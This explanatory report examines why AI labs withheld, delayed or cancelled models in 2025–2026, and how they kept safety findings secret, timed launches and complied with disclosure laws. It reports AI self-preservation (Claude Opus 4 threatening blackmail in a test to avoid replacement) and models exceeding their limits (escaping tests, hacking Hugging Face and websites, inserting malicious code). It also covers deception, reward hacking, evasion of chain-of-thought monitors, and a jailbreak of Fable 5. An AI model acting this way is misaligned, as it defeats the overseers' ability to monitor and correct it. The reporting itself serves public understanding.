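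Later evidence made the general claim more believable. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most were by Mythos 5, the Preview's successor. On September 1, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI concluded that its own next model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would spread quickly, and they did. None of this confirms the number or severity of the flaws Anthropic claimed in April.

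Anthropic may also have restricted the release because it lacked the computing capacity to offer the model to everyone. The prices fit this explanation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a bit shorter than a word), five times the price of an Opus model. At that price, $100 million buys at most 800 billion output tokens. That is plenty for about 50 organizations, but split among 10 million ordinary users it would be 80,000 tokens each, which a coding agent can easily use up in a day or two. So Anthropic could have had ample capacity for its partners and far too little for the public. However, price is only a rough guide to the cost of running a model, since a company can also charge a lot because its customers will pay.

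### Fable 5 goes on sale, disappears and returns

Labs made four more prominent decisions of this kind between June and September 2026.

| Model | What the lab announced | Who got access, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General release on June 9 | Everyone from June 9 to 12, nobody until July 1, then everyone again |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview on June 26 | About 20 companies at first, with a general release planned within weeks |
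| GPT-6 Astra | Delay in August, release on September 3 | Selected organizations first, then paying users; advanced cyber abilities stayed restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation confirmed on September 28 | No customers |

Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 automatically handed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Fortune that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, and conceded that Fable would block some harmless requests at first.

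Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. The US government, the UK institute and several private groups had also helped test the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total.

Three days after the launch, the government effectively shut the model down. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

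The cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These results suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers no new capabilities.

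Even so, Anthropic was in an awkward position. In April it had said publicly that models of this class were dangerous without very good safeguards, and in June it had to tell the government that a hole in those safeguards was minor. Both statements can be true, because safeguards that block many harmless requests can fail on borderline ones without letting anything serious through. But an official who took the April warning seriously could hardly be expected to take the company's word that the hole was minor.

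The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

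When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, and after that they had to pay for credits. Safety doesn't explain the limit, since the model was equally safe before and after July 7. The limit suggests that capacity was a concern, and serving the model to people on flat-rate subscriptions was presumably very expensive.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

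By the end of June, labs were no longer the only ones deciding whether to withhold a model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff about the plan that Wednesday, according to The Information, and said that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

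OpenAI launched the preview on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies took part, each approved by the government. OpenAI used softer language, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. The June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access. But OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse, having just watched the government switch off its main competitor's best model.

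OpenAI plainly did not want credit for caution when it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. It said the model's cyberattack ability had not reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It expected GPT-5.6 to be better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. It also complained that this kind of process kept good tools from the people who needed them and should not become the long-term default. A reader who saw only the words "limited preview" might have put GPT-5.6 in the same category as Mythos Preview, although OpenAI didn't claim that its model was too dangerous to sell.

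### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI's next delay was its own decision. In early August it said it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Axios wrote that this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful. In July several of its models, not including Astra, had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It also held back certain larger training runs for future versions until August 28, so it was slowing work on later products as well as delaying a finished one.

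Anthropic publicly took the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, just before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards meant it did not need to stop. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (ones that pursue things their developers didn't intend). He also argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. The usual argument about precaution and marketing overlooks the motive of keeping employees.

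On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that the new safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never tried.

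OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 under the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations would get the model first, and paying users would get it "in the coming days." OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with wider access for approved defenders to follow.

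The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers monitor these models partly by reading that reasoning, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. Although OpenAI stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, the company was releasing its most dangerous model to date after one of its main ways of monitoring it had become less reliable.

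### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

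This warning was less useful as advertising than the one about Mythos Preview. Telling people that a model is frighteningly good at finding software flaws also tells them that it writes and understands code well, but hardly anyone wants to buy a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also appears to have confirmed the news only because a newspaper already had it, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely.

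Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell.

### How to judge a withheld release

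A lab can withhold a model out of caution, for publicity or because it can't serve everyone, and often for more than one of these reasons. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which parts of the decision each motive explains than to look for a single true motive. The first step is to establish whether the lab made the decision at all, since the government made the request in the case of GPT-5.6.

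1. **Find out whether outsiders could verify the danger.** Look for tests by people the lab doesn't pay, and for claims that a third party can confirm, such as a flaw that a software maintainer has fixed. Check who chose the testers and whether they could publish bad news without losing access.
2. **Estimate the revenue the lab gave up.** What matters is the length of the delay and how much more the new model would have earned than the products already on sale. Subtract anything the lab earned from restricted access.
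3. **Compare the lab's stated conditions for release with what it did.** A condition that the lab published before it had a model to sell is better than one it wrote for the occasion. "When our safeguards are ready" is weak, because the lab decides when that is.
4. **Watch what happens when a rival releases something similar.** If the lab drops its restrictions at once and its safeguards haven't improved, competition was probably driving the policy. This test can mislead, because once the same ability is freely available elsewhere, even a sincere lab has less reason to hold back.

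When a lab limits access because it is short of capacity, the price is high, and the lab keeps rationing the model after saying the safety problem is solved.

The first test is the hardest to pass, because the lab normally chooses who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice, partly so that testers would not worry about losing access if they shared unflattering results. No such board chose the participants in Project Glasswing, although Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like it.

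### Mythos Preview and Astra under these tests

In April, outsiders could verify only part of the danger from Mythos Preview. Maintainers had confirmed and fixed some of the flaws, and the hashes would let people check others later, but nobody outside could check the claim of "thousands" of flaws. Anthropic had also chosen which organizations got access, and a few of them, including Amazon and Google, had invested in the company. At least one partner was willing to produce very bad news for Anthropic despite these apparent conflicts of interest, since a report by Amazon's researchers led to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June.

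Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales. There is no public estimate of what those sales would have been worth, and many customers would have bought very little at the Preview's price. Axios cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his talk of danger, though another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. The objections suggest that the warnings weren't purely a sales technique, since investors were among those with the most to gain from one.

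Anthropic had said that wider access depended on better safeguards, and it built them before releasing Fable 5. But it never published how much protection would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it ended the nine-week delay because the safeguards were sufficient or because the business could not tolerate a longer one.

Rivals did not seriously test the policy that spring, because OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Fable 5 came out before GPT-5.6. Anthropic was still restricting its strongest cyber tools in October, a month after Astra's release, though qualifying security professionals could by then apply for three tiers of access.

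Precaution is the best explanation for Anthropic's decision to withhold the Preview. It also explains the access rules and extra safeguards better than marketing does, though marketing better explains the name, the list of famous partners and the confident tone of the announcement. A shortage of computing capacity probably made the decision easier, and the high price in April and the usage limits in July both suggest there was one. But Anthropic would have had reason to restrict the model even with plenty of chips.

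Astra does better on some of these tests. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in a published framework, delayed the model when it might have crossed that threshold, and explained what it had changed before release. It did this while Anthropic was selling a powerful competing model and saying publicly that it saw no need to pause. The delay lasted only several weeks, and customers could use GPT-5.6 during it, so the lost revenue may have been modest. Pausing the training of future models was a more convincing sacrifice, because a lab can't recover that time with a bigger launch campaign.

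The evidence about Astra's danger came mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, of whether the model behaves as intended. The institute also evaluated how easily people can monitor it. These evaluations are valuable, but they don't test whether Astra can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework that August, having decided that much of it was out of date. It had good reasons to, but revising rules while applying them makes it harder for others to tell whether a lab has kept them.

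Many paying subscribers still couldn't use the model after OpenAI had declared the safeguards good enough. Altman apologized for a "messy rollout" but didn't give them a firm date, according to ZURB. Poor organization or a shortage of capacity seems a likelier explanation for the delay than caution, especially as OpenAI was also running extra monitoring on Astra that it said took a lot of computing power.

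The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best reason to take the August delay seriously. If a lab always decides after a pause that its model is safe enough to sell, the pause may be a formality. OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to sell, then decided within the month that the successor was not.

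## Keeping models, technical details and safety findings secret

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed Astra, outsiders knew that the models existed and could argue about the decisions. They have much less information when a lab keeps a model secret, or sells one without disclosing how it made the model or the results of its safety tests.

### Models that stay inside the lab

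A lab can profit from a model it never sells. Its engineers use the model to write code and finish products sooner, and its researchers use it to run experiments that improve later models. If the model is too slow or expensive to offer to millions of people, the lab can have it write worked solutions to hard problems, then train a cheaper model on them and sell that one instead. As a hypothetical example, if a lab spent $8 billion a year on research and an internal model made that spending 5% more productive, the model would be worth $400 million a year even without customers.

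Keeping a model internal also saves money, because the lab doesn't need the chips to serve the public or all the filters that stop strangers from misusing the model. It also prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers. But the lab loses sales, along with any customers who leave for a competitor whose best model is available. Keeping a model internal therefore makes most sense when it is very good at the lab's own work and only slightly better than the lab's public models at everything else.

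Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in its risk report of August 14, 2026, seems to fit that description. Anthropic said it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, but was only 1.5 points ahead on a broader index of capability, or about a month of normal progress. thezvi guessed that Anthropic had deliberately not given Model 2 a full set of general skills, but also thought it might be too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors. Anthropic had told Axios only that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions.

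Anthropic was also less sure than before of what its best model could do. It said its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in capability. If Model 2 had been public, thousands of users would soon have added their own evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic could do that. The report covered events only up to July 15, so the public read about the model at least a month late.

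Internal-only models can bring a lab a lot of publicity. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

Mills's November 24 article mainly reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. One problem it describes comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety guardrails. The other is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring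 them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to never release the strongest models and sell only products built on them, for example for business or science.

The article is better evidence of the mood inside the labs than of what the models do, because it contains no test results and staff worried enough to talk to a reporter aren't a random sample. But their complaints resemble OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

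The last point is right and weakens the case for the third proposal. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but does much less to stop the model from causing harm by itself, because staff may give it access to source code, company messages and the internet. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were also unreleased.

### Technical details

Labs used to say much more about how their models worked. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of its training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, omitted both, along with the model's architecture, hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." It said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it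 on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI gave the two reasons together, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. He expected that to change. The competitive reason is plausible, because a rival that knows a model's size and training recipe can avoid repeating many expensive failed experiments. The safety reason depended mostly on the same fact, since the same details would also help a careless developer.

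Secrecy about data also makes it harder for copyright owners to learn whether a lab used their work, an advantage that OpenAI did not list. But it hinders science, because outside researchers who find that a model is biased, or unusually good at some task, can't easily trace the cause if they don't know what it was trained on.

Labs are not becoming more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95. Part of the fall came from harder questions and newly included companies, so it overstates how much any one lab changed. The companies were least open about training data, computing power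 and how people use the models. IBM's score suggests that a company can answer most of these questions and stay in business, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and has fewer valuable secrets to protect.

### Late and missing system cards

Withholding safety findings is harder to justify, since a rival can't build a model from a list of another model's failures. Still, labs have sometimes published them late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon let free users of the Gemini app try it, but published a model card (Google's name for a shorter kind of system card) only about three weeks later. Goldman (2025) reported in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that a specialist in AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome."

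Google explained that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already done the safety testing and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. That is a weak reason to delay the card for a model that anyone with a Google account could use, though it would be fair for a test with a few hundred people, because users face the same risks whatever the company calls the release.

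OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not "frontier". This was a better argument than Google's, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a card two days later, and an extra document on a weaker model might have told readers little. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than the model many programmers were using. A lab can also avoid almost any voluntary promise if it defines the terms, and OpenAI alone had decided which models counted as frontier.

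### Does candor get punished?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, the company gave the model access to an invented firm's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace the model with a newer one and was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to think about the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer kept it running. In another test, it reported apparent wrongdoing by its users to the authorities.

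News outlets ran headlines that the model "resorted to blackmail," and people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would learn to say less. The testers had built the scenario to force a choice between shutdown and manipulation, a detail easily lost in a headline. A company that never ran the test would have avoided such headlines, though its model might have behaved just as badly.

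The same thing happened when Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a lapse in the company's safeguards. The Next Web covered it under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The coverage was fair, since the lapse had lasted 11 months and readers deserved to know about it, but it was still unpleasant for Anthropic, which had volunteered the information.

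It is harder to establish whether this makes labs hide things. Nobody has documented a lab suppressing a finding because of the Opus 4 coverage, though a successful suppression would leave little trace. Anthropic itself did not cut back on disclosure, and its system card for Mythos Preview, 11 months later, was about twice as long as the one for Opus 4. Labs also face criticism for staying silent, as Google and OpenAI did over their missing cards, and specialists sometimes reward candor. thezvi had been skeptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because the August one voluntarily disclosed so much alarming material.

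Bad press over frank safety reports probably most discourages labs that don't already have a reputation for openness. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so a frank report helps its image with some customers even when the findings are bad. A lab without that reputation gets the bad headline and little of the credit. If every lab had to run and publish the same tests, a bad result would no longer make one company look uniquely dangerous.

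### What the law requires labs to publish

Several governments now require some safety reporting, but what a lab must publish depends mainly on whether it releases the model.

| Rule | Event that triggers publication | What the public gets | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Making a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties | A report summarizing the assessments of catastrophic risk | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
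| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | The same | Much the same | Confidential summaries to a state office, normally every three months |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | A summary of the training content, and sometimes a summary of the safety report | Mostly outside the rules, with some uncertainty |

The California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have heavier duties. They must publish a general safety framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and manage the risks of internal use. When they deploy a new frontier model, or before, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the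 results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, alter or copy it, or build it into their own software. This includes a limited preview for paying customers, but not access given mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate the model. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Developers send the quarterly summaries on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

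Incident reports do cover internal models. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. From January 2027, the public will get an annual report of these incidents, but only anonymized and combined.

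Google and OpenAI would have more trouble defending their 2025 decisions under this law. It requires a report when a model becomes available, so calling a widely available model experimental would probably not excuse a late one. The law also sets a numerical computing threshold for "frontier" models, but labs rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model meets it. Each large developer also explains in its own framework when it considers a model "substantially modified," which leaves it some room to update models without a new report.

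The law also leaves out much of what made the Opus 4 card interesting. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A lab could reasonably conclude that a blackmail test set in a fictional company falls outside that definition. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties.

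New York passed a similar law and then amended it to follow California's more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires publication in the same circumstances as California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A developer needs the state office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

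These state laws may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that US Senate negotiators were working on in September. The bill would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

European rules have labs tell regulators more and the public less than California's do, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) also points out. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report by the time they put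 a model on the market. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act does require every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, so labs must reveal a little of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4.

The Act's preamble says its duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model only internally, unless that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption covers Model 2, which never reached customers but wrote code and produced data at a company that sells AI models. A regulator could argue that this work made the model essential to Anthropic's products, and Anthropic could reply that it would have built them anyway, a bit more slowly.

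Tying public reports to a model's release will matter more if labs follow the advice of employees who want to keep the strongest models internal. Public reports would then cover only the weaker models, and the public would learn about the most capable ones from voluntary disclosures, leaks and anonymized summaries.

### Who should know what

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that whether openness is good depends on what a lab is open about. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, because more people can use an idea once it is public. But he worried about the period when someone is close to building very powerful AI. If the leading developer has shared its code and scientific results, its rivals will be close behind, and it may lose its lead if it adopts any safety measure that takes time or makes the system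 perform worse. A secretive leader has a bigger lead and can give up some of it for safety. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was good in both the short and the long run.

A lead only helps if the lab uses it to work on safety, and secrecy makes that hard for anyone else to check. Secrecy can also concentrate power in one company, a danger Bostrom took seriously. And labs lose secrets when researchers change employers, so the lead may be smaller than the lab thinks.

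His distinction still works well for the GPT-4 details. Publishing the full training recipe of a frontier model would help competitors a great deal and most of the public very little, so labs have good reason to keep it secret. Safety findings are harder to classify because many of them also reveal what a model can do. This is why the leading labs in Ding's model so often withheld their warnings. A detailed account of a biological weapons test, for example, could also help someone trying to make such a weapon.

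Labs can handle much of this by removing dangerous passages. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had cut text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It showed the cuts to an internal review team and planned to show them to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. SB 53 allows similar redactions, but a lab must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

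When a lab discloses a safety failure, other labs can look for the same problem. According to thezvi, Anthropic checked its test runs only after events at OpenAI prompted it to, and discovered that its models had had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and had hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic might have continued to miss these problems if OpenAI had kept its own failure secret.

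Outside assessors can also look at material that the public can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes getting access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that checking a whole company periodically is a more promising way to assess misalignment than checking one model at its public release. Periodic checks would also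 catch models like Model 2.

The companies could not veto METR's public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and they could remove details about themselves. METR acknowledged that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected which redactions it chose to challenge. Assessors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

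## Choosing the date and raising expectations beforehand

A model that a lab intends to sell usually stays secret only until its launch. The lab watches its competitors when choosing the date. In the weeks before, it can build excitement about the model or try to temper it.

### Launches timed against rivals

Google scheduled its 2024 developer conference, Google I/O, for May 14. On May 13 OpenAI held a livestream to announce GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and respond to what a camera showed it. Before the livestream, Android Authority (2024) wrote that people had first expected an OpenAI launch on May 9, and that OpenAI now seemed to want to upstage Google. Google did some upstaging too. Business Insider reported that just before the livestream, Google posted a clip of its Gemini assistant describing a stage seen through a phone camera.

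Google had published its conference date about two months earlier, so OpenAI must have known about the clash, but it is harder to show that OpenAI chose May 13 because of it. The most direct claim comes from lawsuits that families and users filed in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* summarizes the plaintiffs' unproven allegation that Altman learned of Google's plans for May 14 and ordered GPT-4o released a day earlier. A year later, BGR's *Will ChatGPT Steal Google's Thunder Again Ahead Of I/O 2025?* (2025) found no sign of another OpenAI event on the eve of the conference, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have made a habit of this timing.

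The evidence that the date put pressure on safety testing is better. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pushed to finish a new set of catastrophic-risk tests in time. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The Sun Journal, which carried the Post's article, quoted an employee saying that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that a member of the company's preparedness team conceded that the timing was tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

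The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the lawsuits, says OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into that week to beat Gemini. The Post's reporting supports the short testing period and the fixed date, but not the motive. Outside testers had also had early versions of the model for several months, so OpenAI's testing cannot have been limited to that week.

The clearest sign of deliberate timing is a launch that Anthropic moved by 15 minutes. *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming, on February 5, 2026, minutes after Anthropic released an upgraded Claude. Both companies had chosen the same date and time, according to ForkLog, and Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. The only obvious reason to do that is to be first. The shared date is weaker evidence, because each company had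 its own reason to want a new product that week. *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, from OODA Loop, notes that both were about to run rival Super Bowl advertisements that Sunday.

### A crowded September

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, quotes Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, as saying the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the startup Farsight, said labs could know each other's plans because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers and can watch how much is available, and because gossip travels very fast in the industry.

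Altman gave CNBC a more mundane explanation, saying that labs were all moving to "faster cadences" and that people were "getting back after summer vacation," as quoted in AI Founders' *Four Labs Shipped New Models in One Week. Switching Still Isn't Safe* (2026). A shared calendar can bunch launches together even if no lab is reacting to another. OpenAI had also delayed Astra in August over its cyberattack abilities, so Astra's launch date depended partly on the progress of its safeguards. Anthropic could have hurried to launch first, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

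Labs also release so many models that some launches will fall on the same day by chance. Last Week in AI (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. Counting the first week's releases, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched something on at least three days that month, which had 21 US working days. If each had picked three working days at random, they would have shared at least one about 39% of the time, since 816 of OpenAI's 1,330 possible choices avoid all of Anthropic's days.

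The double launch on September 22 therefore doesn't need a special explanation, though it looked odd after a summer of talk about caution. Campbell (2026) commented in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." The date of GPT-6.1 Sol is just as ambiguous. It came out a day after Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, drawing attention away from the cancellation or keeping to a date it had set weeks before.

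Labs don't always fully control the release date. GPT-5.6 became generally available on the same Thursday in July 2026 as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* said the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

### Hints, demonstrations and early access

The easiest way to build anticipation is for an executive to drop hints. In spring 2024 an unidentified chatbot that seemed to rival GPT-4 appeared on a public test site, and Altman made what Fortune (2024) called "winking references" to it on X. People correctly concluded that it was OpenAI's. His hints about future models are harder to judge at the time, but some can be checked later. In August 2025 he said that GPT-6 would arrive faster than GPT-5, which had taken about two and a half years, and that its big advance would be memory, according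 to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra did arrive faster, 13 months after GPT-5, but at launch OpenAI mostly promoted cybersecurity and computer use.

Promising a specific date is riskier because everyone can see if the lab misses it. Altman did this on Friday, May 10, 2024, when he announced the GPT-4o event for 10 a.m. Pacific time the following Monday. Three days' notice is enough to gather an audience and leaves little time for problems to arise. OpenAI was less precise about when users would get GPT-4o's new voice mode. It demonstrated the feature at the event, but most paying subscribers did not get it until September.

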